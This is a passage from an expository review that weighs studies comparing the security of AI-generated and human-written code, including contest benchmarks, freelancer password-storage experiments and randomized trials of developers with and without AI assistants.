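Zhao and colleagues wanted mistakes that developers had actually made, because these represent the traps that arise in practice better than flaws planted by researchers. Wu and colleagues favoured large repairs because they are harder to get right, and large projects because they show whether an agent neglects security while trying to make the code work. Both choices suit a benchmark meant to expose weaknesses in AI models. If most tasks were easy, nearly every model would pass them and the results would reveal little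 about where to improve.

Neither team measured how well programmers new to the projects do on the same tasks. Asare and colleagues saw a similar gap in their own work and called for a study of developers working with and without an AI tool, which they later ran. For SusVibes and LSCBench, the simplest such study would give such programmers the same written request as the AI, including any reminder about security. They would have to work without AI or internet access, since the repairs are public.

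This would be expensive but feasible. The smallest LSCBench tasks typically involve about 94 lines of code. If 100 programmers each attempted a different one, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, small enough to tell a 47% failure rate from a 75% one. Having several programmers attempt each task would be better still, because it would show which mistakes are common. For example, the six models printed the password in syft's reports, as the original programmer had. Repeated attempts would show whether most people make the same mistake or hardly anyone does, in which case the models have a weakness that the original programmer's error happens to conceal.

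## AI and human solutions to the same programming tasks

Collecting human solutions from programming contests costs less than hiring programmers to attempt the tasks in SusVibes or LSCBench. Many people solve each contest problem, and the problems aren't selected for having once led a programmer to introduce a vulnerability. Researchers can give the same problems to an AI and run the same detectors on both sets of code.

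### 851 contest problems

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and human solutions using VulBench-CPP, a collection of 8,918 C++ programs for 851 contest problems. The 1,695 human-written programs, at most two per problem, come from CodeContests, a 2021 dataset. Three models with downloadable weights wrote the other 7,223: Google's Gemma 3 27B, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B. Each model answered each problem three times. The prompt asked for an efficient program and did not mention security.

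Mahmud and colleagues compiled the programs with sanitizers and ran them on the problems' public tests. Sanitizers add checks that make a program report an error if it reads or writes outside the memory it was given, or if a number grows too large for its storage. No attacker will target a contest program, but the same errors in a web server could let an attacker take over the server.

The sanitizers reported errors in 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. Many of these programs never ran, because 291 of the problems had no public tests. Among programs that ran at least one test, the rates were 15.5% for AI programs and 4.3% for human ones. Errors from numbers growing too large were about eight times as common in the AI code, and one type of memory overflow was about ten times as common. Only one major type of error, reading outside an array, was more common in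 the human code.

Solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so Mahmud and colleagues grouped programs by problem in their statistical model. They also adjusted for the share of tests that each program passed. The odds of an error are the number of programs with an error divided by the number without one. After both adjustments, these odds were 2.15 times as high for AI code as for human code (95% confidence interval 1.52 to 3.03). Without the adjustments, they were about 4 times as high among programs that ran a test.

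Each model's error rate varied by less than two percentage points across its three rounds, so a few unusually bad answers do not explain this gap.

### Why the detectors disagree

Static analysis showed no such gap. Cppcheck flagged 45% of the human programs and 34% to 46% of the AI programs, depending on the model. Longer programs get more warnings, and at equal length the AI code had lower odds of a warning (odds ratio 0.68). But most warnings concerned untidy code, such as a variable that the program sets but never uses, so they are weak evidence about security.

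Mahmud and colleagues also used bounded model checking, which checks a program without running it. Their tool, ESBMC, turns the program into a logical formula in which the inputs are unknowns. A solver then searches for input values that would break a rule, such as keeping array accesses within bounds. Loops could make the formula endless, so ESBMC copies each loop's body a fixed number of times, ten in this study, and ignores later iterations.

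ESBMC reported a violation in 60.1% of the human programs and 56.9% of the AI programs on which it reached a verdict. Among the programs with a verdict that had also run a test, the odds ratio was 0.75, so the AI code now looked better.

One example is Gemma's program for a problem called "Bear and Raspberry", which reads a number *n* and later calculates *n* − 1. ESBMC reported that the subtraction overflows if *n* is the lowest possible value, about −2.1 billion. No test includes such a value, because *n* is the length of a list. The program would never reach the subtraction with such a value anyway, because it first tries to create a list with *n* entries, and C++ stops with an error if *n* is negative.

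For "Divisor Subtraction", Gemma wrote a loop that adds one to a counter on each iteration. With large inputs, the loop runs more than two billion times and the counter overflows. The sanitizers caught this overflow in three of eight tests. ESBMC examined ten iterations and reported no violation.

The two methods therefore flagged mostly different programs. Of the programs that ran a test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and ESBMC flagged 1,280, but both flagged only 120. Of the 537 that only the sanitizers flagged, ESBMC reached no verdict on 438 and passed the other 99.

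ESBMC also reached verdicts on 59% of the human programs but only 33% to 39% of each model's. At first it could not read 90% of the human programs, largely because contest programmers often load the whole standard library with a single line that ESBMC can't process. Mahmud and colleagues replaced that line and made two other small edits, which cut the unreadable share to 21.5%. They treat the ESBMC comparison as descriptive because the programs ESBMC can decide may not be typical of the rest.

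The sanitizers give better evidence than ESBMC of errors that occur on a contest's inputs. ESBMC's approach is in principle closer to an attacker's, because an attacker can send a website any input. But contest problems state the limits of every input, so neither the human nor the AI solutions needed to handle values outside those limits.

### What accepted solutions leave out

A contest's judging system runs each submission on a set of tests and accepts it only if every answer is right. All the human programs in VulBench-CPP had been accepted. If a person had submitted Gemma's "Divisor Subtraction" program, the overflowing counter would have produced a wrong answer and kept the program out of the collection, but Gemma's version was included. The filter thus removes many of the errors that sanitizers detect, but only from the human programs.

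The AI programs show how strong such a filter can be. The table splits the programs that ran at least one test by whether they passed every test. The middle row is calculated by subtraction from the counts that Mahmud and colleagues report.

| Programs | AI: sanitizer errors | Human: sanitizer errors |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all tests | 14 of 764 (1.8%) | 27 of 748 (3.6%) |
| Failed at least one test | 600 of 3,203 (18.7%) | 16 of 247 (6.5%) |
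| All that ran a test | 614 of 3,967 (15.5%) | 43 of 995 (4.3%) |

Keeping only the AI programs that passed every test cuts their error rate from 15.5% to 1.8%, half the human rate. This doesn't show that working AI code is safer, because the models passed all the tests only 19% of the time, probably on the easier problems, while the human programs that passed include solutions to harder ones. The reversal is also based on only 41 programs with errors.

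Adjusting for the test pass rate only partly corrects for the difference in how often the human and AI programs work. All 247 human programs that failed a test had once been accepted. Many of them may be sound and have failed for incidental reasons, such as a test that expected one particular answer when the problem had several right ones. Most of the AI programs that failed were probably wrong. Comparing the two groups at the same pass rate can therefore match broken AI code with sound human code.

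The adjusted odds ratio of 2.15 also averages over two very different groups of programs and describes neither well. By the counts in the table, the ratio is about 0.5 among programs that passed every test and 3.3 among those that failed at least one.

Researchers should compare a model's first attempt with a person's first attempt, whether or not the judge accepted it. CodeContests also contains rejected submissions, so researchers could at least add some failed human attempts. Alternatively, they could let the models see the test results and try again, as contestants do, and then compare the models' finished programs with the contestants'.

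The models were also far from the strongest available, and Mahmud and colleagues make no claim about frontier systems. Of the 614 AI programs with errors, 600 had failed a test. A model that solves most of the problems might therefore have a much lower error rate, and the gap between AI and human programs could shrink or disappear.

### Functions rewritten from their descriptions

Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, started with about 507,000 human-written Python and Java functions from public GitHub repositories instead of contest puzzles. ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder each wrote their own version of every function. The models were already old when the paper came out. The ChatGPT code, for example, came from GPT-3.5 in April 2023.

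In September 2026 the same team published a larger version, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, which added about 280,000 functions in C. It reuses the Python and Java results, so it doesn't confirm them independently. The table shows the share of functions in which Semgrep, a static analysis tool, reported at least one security issue.

| Language | Human | OpenAI model | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
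|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The human code had the best security results in Python and Java, although Qwen's code was almost as good in Python. The gap in Java was large, and many of DeepSeek's additional flaws there came from writing sensitive information to logs and leaving debugging code in place.

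In both studies, the models received only the function's signature (its name and inputs) and its docstring, a comment that describes what the function does. Somebody had already designed the function by then. The original programmer could also see the rest of the project and knew how its code would use the function.

This difference can affect what Semgrep finds. Suppose a function has to compress a folder. Its original author might call a helper elsewhere in the project, which might pass a command to the operating system. A model without access to that helper has to write the command itself. If the command includes text from outside the program, an attacker may be able to add other commands. Semgrep checked each function separately, so it could flag the AI's version and miss the same weakness in the human project. This may partly explain why Semgrep reported 13,419 such findings in ChatGPT's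 Python code and 2,243 in the human code.

The human functions are also a filtered baseline, though less strictly filtered than accepted contest solutions. They come from repositories that the original collectors had sorted by popularity, and some had probably been corrected over years, while the models wrote theirs in a single attempt.

In C, the security results depend on the measure. The human code had the most findings, 58,061, compared with 36,973 to 49,907 for the models. It also had the highest number of severe findings, 13,565 compared with 5,941 to 11,491, mainly because people wrote more code that could overflow a block of memory. But the human functions averaged 26 lines and the AI ones about 11. Dividing total findings by average length gives roughly 8 per thousand lines for the human code, 10 for Qwen, 12 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and 25 for DeepSeek.

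The count per function is the fairer measure if the short functions do the whole job, but the count per line is better if they are short because they leave out part of it. It is hard to choose between the two because neither study tested whether the functions worked. Qwen's figure for C is also low partly because 16% of its C answers were empty or unreadable, which left Semgrep no function to check.

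*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* also tests a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 of the tasks. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. Semgrep found security issues in 30.2% of Claude's functions and 22.7% of the human ones. Most of the gap was in Python, where the rates were 28.0% for Claude and 15.5% for humans. The difference in Java was not statistically significant.

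However, the researchers chose these tasks because at least two of the older models had produced several defects or security issues of the same kind on them. SusVibes did the opposite and only included tasks where the human code had failed. Claude's results were not used to choose the tasks, but it repeated the same kind of problem in 63% of them, so it evidently shares some of the older models' weaknesses. The test therefore probably exaggerates how much worse Claude is than people on ordinary tasks.

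*LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) states that recent studies "consistently find" more security issues in AI-generated code than in human baselines. That claim fits the Python and Java results, but not the severe findings in C or the ESBMC results in C++.

### One student as the human baseline

*Comparing Human and LLM Generated Code* (Licorish, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4's solutions to 72 Python tasks, generated in April 2024, with those of a fourth-year computing student. GPT-4's code passed 87.3% of the tests, and the student's passed 54.9%. Bandit, a static analysis tool, rated 60% of the security issues in GPT-4's code as high severity, compared with 45% of those in the student's.

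A study in which one student solves all 72 tasks samples only one person. If that student habitually writes passwords into the code, the habit can show up in every task that needs a password, while a different student might never do it. More tasks would give a better estimate of this student's flaw rate but would not show how other people differ.

Suppose programmers' personal flaw rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If *k* people share the tasks equally, the differences between them add 10/√*k* points of uncertainty to the estimated average flaw rate. That is about 1.2 points with 72 people writing one program each, but 10 points with one person, however many tasks that person completes. Licorish and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one student limits their findings.

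A baseline drawn from many authors can also be atypical. *Secure Coding with AI* (2025) describes an earlier comparison of GPT's code with answers from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. The human snippets had 302 vulnerabilities and GPT's had 248. But people often write such answers to explain one point, and may leave out safeguards they would include in a finished product.

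### Conditions for a fair comparison

Egli and Balebako criticise several of these designs and propose conditions for what they call a "species-fair" comparison. People and AI should get the same instructions, and their code should run in the same environment, with the same software libraries and hardware. Researchers should match expertise, for instance by deciding which models to compare with students and which with senior developers. They should check the security only of code that works.

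By these standards, Cotroneo and colleagues gave the models a different task from the human programmers. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in AI code but did not examine security. Its problem is that some prompts included worked examples and that the researchers gave one version of the model extra training. Egli and Balebako argue that this would be fair only if people also had several attempts.

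One study tested its method on 13 Python exercises, which five OpenAI models each attempted 60 times. About two thirds of the attempts produced the correct output. Some of the rest failed for reasons unrelated to programming skill, such as printing an answer in words instead of writing a program.

The human solutions to some of the exercises came from high-ranking entrants in Advent of Code, a yearly series of programming puzzles. All the human programs worked. Egli and Balebako call this a ceiling effect, because a model can at best equal a human score of 100%. The score also doesn't show how often ordinary programmers succeed. The exercises produced too few security findings for a firm comparison, although the models and people seemed to make similar mistakes on the same exercises.

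Comparing only working code makes sense, since few people would publish a program that doesn't run. But VulBench-CPP shows that this can distort the result. If the models solve only the easy problems and people solve the hard ones too, removing the failures leaves a different set of tasks for each group. Researchers could compare only the problems that both groups solved, or let both keep correcting their code until it passes.

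Comparing a model with developers of similar skill can give a misleading measure of harm, because those may not be the developers it replaces. Researchers might compare a strong model with senior developers, for example, when a shop owner who uses it would otherwise have hired a rushed freelancer.

Egli and Balebako concede that giving people and models the same prompt may not suit how either works, but accept this to get comparable results. Allowing only one prompt and one answer rules out steps that both could take in practice. A freelancer who receives a two-sentence request can call the owner to ask whether customers will save their cards, and a coding agent can search the shop's existing files and test the page before handing it over.

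Giving the freelancer and the AI the same two sentences of instructions would show which of them uses those instructions better. To find out which login page the shop would end up with, researchers would have to let each work in their usual way. Any difference might then come partly from the instructions, which would be a flaw in a test of ability but not in an estimate of net risk, because an owner who switches from a freelancer to an AI changes the instructions as well as the author.

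## What developers write without AI help

Researchers at the University of Bonn came close to measuring how a rushed freelancer would build a shop's login page. In studies published between 2017 and 2020, they paid students, freelancers and company developers to write a website's user registration code, then checked how each person stored the passwords. AI coding assistants were not yet common, so the results show what people wrote on their own.

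### Passwords in plain text

For *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues paid 40 computer science students €100 each to work for up to eight hours in a laboratory on the registration page of a university social network. They asked half the students to store the passwords securely. They told the other half that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use, and didn't mention security. A solution counted as secure if it stored at least a hash of the password.

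Twelve of the 20 students who were asked for security met that standard, and none of the other 20 did. Of the students who were not asked, two tried and gave up, eight did not know that hashing and salting mattered for stored passwords, and three said that getting the page to work was more important.

Many students said they would have protected the passwords for a real employer. To test this, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired 43 people through Freelancer.com to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photos. They excluded one who suspected it was a study. In their first submission, 4 of the 21 freelancers who were not asked for security hashed the passwords, compared with 13 of the 21 who were asked.

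In *Replication*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2020) openly advertised the same job as research and got almost the same result, so the pretence made little difference. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) gave 80 freelancers a similar task in 2024 and allowed AI tools. Of the 40 who were not instructed to use AI, 22 reported using none. The table shows how many people in each study hashed the passwords in their first submission.

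| Who wrote the code | Security not mentioned | Security requested |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers who thought the job was real | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
| Freelancers who knew it was a study | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |
| Freelancers in 2024 who used no AI | 3 of 13 | 7 of 9 |

Across the three groups of freelancers, the totals are 12 of 55 (22%) without a request and 35 of 52 (67%) with one. The 2024 figures are the weakest evidence because those people chose to work without AI and may differ from those who used it.

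*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) describes a study of 36 company developers, recruited through their employers and Xing, a German business network. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students, and chose better hashing settings than the students or the freelancers. But asking for security still made a significant difference to what they wrote.

### How well the passwords were protected

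Storing a hash meets only a minimal standard. The draft IETF standard would reject any hash without a salt, and any use of MD5, an old and very fast hash function. In the 2019 study, five of the 13 freelancers who hashed on request used MD5 without a salt.

The Bonn researchers also scored each solution from 0 to 7, and Yardim and colleagues treat 6 points as the industry standard. In the 2019 study, 2 of the 21 freelancers who were not asked for security reached 6 points on their first attempt, compared with 5 of the 21 who were asked. The request got many more people to do something about security, but only a few more to meet that standard.

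Some freelancers were sure that they had protected the passwords when they had not. Eight used Base64, which rewrites data as letters and digits in a way that anyone can reverse. One of them called the result "very tough to decrypt". Others encrypted the passwords, mostly with a key that included the website's name. A thief who guesses or steals the key can read every password.

When a freelancer handed in plain-text passwords, the researchers replied as a client might and asked for secure storage. Twelve of the 18 freelancers asked then added a hash. A shop owner who hired a freelancer would probably never look inside the database, so the first submissions better estimate what the shop would get.

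Other studies have found higher rates of developers protecting stored passwords. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), 38% of developers remembered to hash the passwords and 14% remembered to salt them. In an earlier online experiment by Acar and colleagues, 162 of 307 GitHub users stored login details securely. The studies had different participants and task wording, so no single percentage describes how often ordinary developers make even this one mistake.

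### The request, the pay and the deadline

Ten freelancers in the 2019 study said security should be part of the client's task description. Three of them had descriptions that did ask for it. One who had stored the passwords in plain text replied that he could not find password encryption in the requirements and might have missed it.

A fair comparison gives developers and the AI the same instructions about security. Veracode's prompts do not mention security, so its results should be compared with those of developers who were not asked for secure code either. In recent experiments, researchers often ask all participants for secure code. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) told all 44 professional developers that the security of their code would be judged, and the group without AI in the Gemini trial by Jost and colleagues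 received a similar instruction. Comparing these developers with an AI that received no such instruction would make the AI look worse than it is.

The evidence on pay is less clear. Naiakshina and colleagues offered some freelancers €100 and others €200. At first, 6 of the 20 offered €100 hashed the passwords, compared with 11 of the 22 offered €200. With groups this small, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.22), but the researchers advise against ruling out an effect.

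Pay affected who took the job. When the description asked for secure storage, 11 of the 31 freelancers offered €100 accepted, compared with 14 of the 20 offered €200. Those who added security later needed a median of about three hours, which is a lot of extra work on a €100 job. One asked for €20 more, while another called it "a piece of cake" and added unsalted MD5 in ten minutes. A client who asks for security but pays little may therefore be choosing from a smaller and perhaps less careful group.

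None of these experiments compared a short deadline with a long one, so they provide little evidence about how much haste matters. The freelancers took 3.2 days on average and had no fixed deadline, though one still blamed a lack of time. In the laboratory, 14 of the 40 students never got the registration page to work. Six of the students asked for security did not attempt it, and all six blamed technical difficulties. This fits a pattern the researchers saw throughout, in which people make the page work first and turn to security if they have time left.

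### Code copied from other people

Every student who stored the passwords securely had copied the code from the internet. Copying helped because those students had looked for a way to protect passwords, and the examples they found were better than anything they wrote themselves. Copying helped the freelancers less. Of the 16 freelancers whose password code Naiakshina and colleagues traced to online sources, seven had copied bcrypt or PBKDF2, which are slow functions made for passwords, but seven had copied MD5 or SHA-1, and two had copied encryption code.

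Acar and colleagues (2016) gave 54 Android developers an unfinished app and four tasks, including storing data and connecting to a server securely. Some could use only Stack Overflow, some only the official documentation and some only books, while the rest could choose freely. The Stack Overflow group's code was less secure than that of the documentation and book groups. But it worked more often than the documentation group's, which helps explain why people use the site. Only 17% of the 139 Stack Overflow threads that participants opened contained secure code.

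Such code also reaches the public. Fischer and colleagues (2017) searched 1.3 million Android apps for security-related code from Stack Overflow and found some in 15.4% of them. Of those apps, 97.9% contained at least one insecure snippet, which is about 196,000 apps, or 15% of the total. An app counts toward the 97.9% even if only one of its ten snippets is insecure, and a single bad answer can spread to thousands of apps, so the figure doesn't measure how often copied code is insecure. It also doesn't show that the developers would have done better without copying.

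ChatGPT later became an alternative to Stack Overflow. Hamer and colleagues (2024) took security-related Java questions from the site, put them to ChatGPT and compared 108 snippets from each source using CodeQL. As mentioned earlier, ChatGPT's code had 18% fewer vulnerabilities, so it was probably slightly safer for a developer who was going to paste in an answer from one or the other. But its snippets still averaged 2.3 vulnerabilities each, against 2.8 for Stack Overflow's, and the ChatGPT of that time is long out of date.

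### Whether professional practice catches the mistakes

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, was not surprised by the freelancers' results. In *Programmers Who Don't Understand Security Are Poor at Security*, he points to how the researchers hired them, how small the project was and how little it paid. A bank would pay more than €200 for a login system, and its developers have colleagues who review their work and frameworks with ready-made protections. By this argument, the experiments make ordinary human code look less secure than it is.

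The company developers' better results support Schneier's point. However, his description of a small job given to a cheap stranger also fits the shop's website, so the freelancer studies provide roughly the right baseline for the shop but too low a baseline for the bank.

Frameworks help only with some flaws. Half the students worked with Spring, which includes a tool for hashing and salting passwords, but developers have to choose to use it. None of the ten Spring users who weren't asked for security used it. Among the students who were asked, 7 of 10 Spring users hashed the passwords, compared with 5 of 10 students whose framework had no such tool. All seven Spring users who hashed the passwords did it well, scoring 6 points each.

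Finifter and Wagner found the same thing in larger projects. They examined nine versions of one web application, each written by a team of three professionals in 30 hours. The frameworks' automatic protections prevented many vulnerabilities. The frameworks often supported secure password storage, but the teams almost never used it. A typical developer's code may therefore be much safer against flaws that the framework blocks by default than against flaws where protection is optional. For this reason, the 22% for passwords should not be applied to other flaws such as SQL injection.

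Review is also less reliable than the objection assumes. In *Code Reviewing as Methodology for Online Security Studies with Developers*, Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues (2021) asked freelancers to review code that stored passwords insecurely. Almost half wanted to release it. If 78% of freelancers leave passwords unhashed and a second freelancer approves half of those pages, 39% of all pages would still go online with unhashed passwords. The real share could be higher, since someone who does not think of hashing while writing code may not think of it while reviewing. A company's security team would presumably do much better than these freelancers.

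Studies of finished software suggest that many mistakes get past whatever checks take place. Egele and colleagues examined more than 11,000 Android apps and found that 88% made at least one of six common cryptography errors. Bonneau and Preibusch studied how 150 websites handled passwords and found weaknesses in all of them. Sites that stored payment details were generally better, while newspapers and similar sites, which had less to lose, were the worst. The baseline depends on the kind of site as well as who builds it, so a shop that saves payment cards should perhaps be compared with other shops rather than with websites in general.

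### Code by people trained to avoid flaws

Other developers have security training and a reason to use it, such as the teams in the contest Build It, Break It, Fix It. Each team writes a program to a given specification, attacks the other teams' programs and then repairs its own. Teams gain points for programs that are correct, fast and secure, and lose points when a rival finds a flaw.

Votipka and colleagues (2020) studied 94 programs from the contest, against which teams had submitted 866 successful attacks. Only 21% of the programs contained a simple mistake, such as an error in a check that the team had meant to include. The teams knew that rivals would attack their programs, but 78% of the programs still had a vulnerability that came from misunderstanding a security concept. For example, some teams encrypted data without also making sure that nobody could alter it.

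An expert baseline should therefore allow for some flaws, whereas tests that compare AI-generated code with perfection in effect set it at zero. The 78% can't be compared with Veracode's 44%, because rival teams had a strong incentive to break the contest programs and the researchers then spent six months reviewing them by hand, while Veracode ran a static tool on single functions. Some contestants were also not experienced professionals, and a bank's security engineers might do better. A fair test against experts would enter AI-generated programs in the same contest and let the same teams attack them.

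## Experiments that gave some developers an AI assistant and others none

Developers usually edit or reject some of a model's suggestions, so testing the model alone can't show how secure their finished code will be. Several research teams have therefore run trials in which some developers do a task with an AI assistant and others do it without one.

### What random assignment compares

Suppose 100 freelancers agree to build the shop's login page, and a coin toss decides whether each may use AI. The two groups should then be about equally skilled and careful, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups get larger. Everyone gets the same instructions, and the same people check all the pages. If the pages built with AI have fewer flaws, the AI is probably the reason. The group without AI, called the control group, shows roughly what the others would have written on their own, so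 it is a direct typical baseline for substituted code.

Such a trial is not designed to measure the additional code that developers might write with AI. Every freelancer builds one page, whereas outside the experiment AI might help her finish three in the same week. The researchers also check the code as submitted, while at a company a colleague might review it first, and might review AI-written code more or less closely than code written by a person.

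The AI group also consists of freelancers. An owner who prompts the AI himself instead of hiring a freelancer may end up with a worse page, because he can't judge the code.

### A shopping list in C

*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) reported the first trial of this kind to focus on security. Students had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, where programmers manage memory by hand. Half of them got code suggestions from one of OpenAI's Codex models as they typed. Of the 105 students who signed up, 58 submitted code, 29 in each group.

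One function had to turn an item on the list into text and store it in a limited block of memory. A student accepted a suggestion that copied in the item's name without limiting its length. The function passed the basic tests, but a very long name would overwrite the memory after the block. Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading all the submissions together and marking flaws like this one.

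The researchers compared the groups with a non-inferiority test. In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume that two groups are equal and check whether the data contradict this. If the data don't, the groups may be equal, or the trial may have been too small to reveal a difference. In a non-inferiority test, researchers instead assume that the new method is worse by more than a chosen margin, and the method passes only if the data make that implausible. Medical researchers use such tests to check that a treatment's side effects are tolerable.

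Sandoval and colleagues chose a margin of 10%. If students without AI made 10 severe flaws per 100 lines, then for the AI group to pass, the data would have to make a rate above 11 implausible. The margin is a judgement, and the researchers note that software security has no accepted value for it.

The AI group had up to 22% fewer severe flaws per line. The non-inferiority test gave p = 0.04 for functions that compiled and p = 0.06 for functions that also passed the basic tests, so only the result for compiling functions meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The trial's best-known finding, that AI raised the rate of severe flaws by no more than 10%, is therefore a moderately supported upper limit rather than a measured increase.

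The result is slightly different per function. Functions that compiled had an average of 2.21 severe flaws in the AI group and 2.09 in the control group, or 6% more with AI. The AI group also got more functions to compile, 204 compared with 139, so its compiling functions contained 451 severe flaws in total, compared with 290 in the control group. Some of the AI group's compiling code is additional, since the students would not have got it to compile without AI. Even a trial with a fixed task can therefore include additional code, which rates per line or per function do not show.

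Sandoval and colleagues also traced where the AI group's flaws came from. Students had typed 60% of the code and 63% of the flaws, so the AI's suggestions were about as flawed as the students' own work. In a later essay, *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026), Sandoval points out that programmers make so many mistakes in C, with or without AI, that these can hide a difference between the groups. He adds that the answer could be the opposite for a web application, where the typical flaws are different.

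### Less secure answers to five short tasks

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues came to a less reassuring conclusion. They gave 47 people, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short tasks. They randomly assigned 33 of them an assistant based on a stronger Codex model, and the other 14 worked without one. Both groups could search the web. The table shows how many people in each group gave a secure answer to each of the five tasks the researchers analysed. The figures for the C task are sums of the paper's more detailed categories.

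| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Add a digital signature to a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a file's path began with the name of the permitted folder. A path can pass this check and still lead outside the folder, because two dots mean "go up one level". Participants who avoided this mistake either already knew about it or learned about it on the web. Perry and colleagues suspect that participants with an assistant searched the web less.

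The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary claim that people with AI wrote "significantly less secure code". The control group had only 14 members, so one person's answer to a task shifts the group's rate of secure answers by about seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues combined all five tasks and adjusted for experience and training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with AI, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056). In separate models for each task, the effect of AI was never significant once they corrected for the number of tests.

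The database result is also uncertain because the paper's text and table disagree. According to the text, 36% of the AI group and 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.041). The table gives 21% for the control group. If the table is right, three people in that group wrote such code instead of one, and the difference could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.3).

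### Why the early trials disagree

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues found no clear effect on security in their one C task, which they note agrees with Sandoval and colleagues' result. Memory mistakes in C are mostly slips, which students and models both make. In the Python tasks, security depended more on choosing a suitable library or knowing about a particular attack. Someone without AI had to look for a library and might see a warning in its documentation. The assistant often suggested libraries that are documented as insecure, and people who copied the code did not need to read the documentation.

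Model quality is a less likely explanation, because the study with the stronger model had the worse result. How people used the models may matter more. Sandoval's students saw short suggestions inside the code they were writing, while Perry's participants asked for code in a separate window and could copy a complete answer.

The two trials also measured security differently, one by severe flaws per line and the other by the share of people who gave a secure answer. Their main results conflict less than the papers' summaries suggest, because both are close to the threshold for statistical significance, on opposite sides of it.

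Asare and colleagues, who had earlier tested Copilot on old vulnerabilities, ran a trial with 25 students and professionals for *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023). They report no major difference in security on the easier of two C problems, but people with Copilot tended to write more secure code on the harder one. Their explanation is that people struggling with a hard problem focus on getting it to work and forget about security, whereas Copilot handles security no worse than usual. With so few participants, this explanation is little more than a plausible idea.

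### Freelancers with and without Gemini

The early trials mostly tested students, with models that are long out of date. The trial by Jost and colleagues is much closer to the shop's situation. They hired developers through Upwork to work in Flask, a Python web framework, and gave them one point for each of five kinds of flaw they avoided. Of the 159 developers in the final sample, 53 worked without AI, 53 used the free version of Google's Gemini chatbot and 53 used the paid version. Two researchers read every submission, then checked their findings with two static analysis tools.

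The mean scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The table shows the share of working submissions with each flaw.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40.4% | 17.1% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Poor checking of input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

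Password storage improved most. Across both Gemini groups, 19% of developers stored passwords insecurely, less than half the rate in the control group. Jost and colleagues did not test individual flaws for significance, but a simple test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.006. Comparing five flaws makes it more likely that at least one will show a low p-value by chance, so this is good evidence but not proof. The free Gemini group did slightly worse than the control group on cross-site scripting and input validation, which offset part of its gain on passwords and SQL injection.

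The shop's AI-written login page lacked a token against request forgery, but 45 of the 47 working submissions in the control group had no defence against it either. Only four developers in the whole trial said they had done anything about it, and none described it as difficult, so most had probably not thought of it. A freelancer like these developers would almost certainly have left out the token too, and might have stored the passwords badly, so the AI's page is probably better than hers would have been. Developers might omit the token less often in Django, which makes it easier to add.

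Security experience made little difference in the control group, where developers who reported some had a mean score of 1.81 and those who reported none had 1.80. Most of those with experience had taken a course or worked on security features, and few had a degree or certificate in the subject. A baseline of developers with "security experience" can therefore perform much the same as a baseline of typical developers.

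### How strong the evidence for an improvement is

Jost and colleagues conclude that Gemini made no significant difference to security. They modelled each score as five pass-or-fail checks and adjusted for developers' experience, workload and confidence in their security skills. The odds of passing a check were 1.54 times as high with paid Gemini as without AI (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.25). The paper gives two p-values for this comparison, 0.025 and 0.065.

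The larger p-value, 0.065, is higher because Tukey's method adjusts for the number of comparisons. Three groups make three pairs, and each additional pair makes it more likely that a large difference will appear by chance. Jost and colleagues set out to look for differences among all three groups, so 0.065 is the right figure for their question. A reader who only ever wanted to compare paid Gemini with no AI could defend using 0.025. The estimated effect is the same in both cases.

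A p-value of 0.065 doesn't show that Gemini had no effect. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, and they acknowledge that the study could have missed a smaller one.

The non-inferiority test that Sandoval and colleagues used is more informative here, and it can be run from the published averages and standard deviations. The control group averaged 3.19 of the five flaws, so with a 10% margin the limit is 3.51. The group with free Gemini averaged 2.93 and the group with paid Gemini averaged 2.74, both significantly below the limit (p of about 0.006 and 0.001). For this task, the trial gives fairly strong evidence that Gemini did not make working code much less secure, and weaker evidence that the paid version made it more secure.

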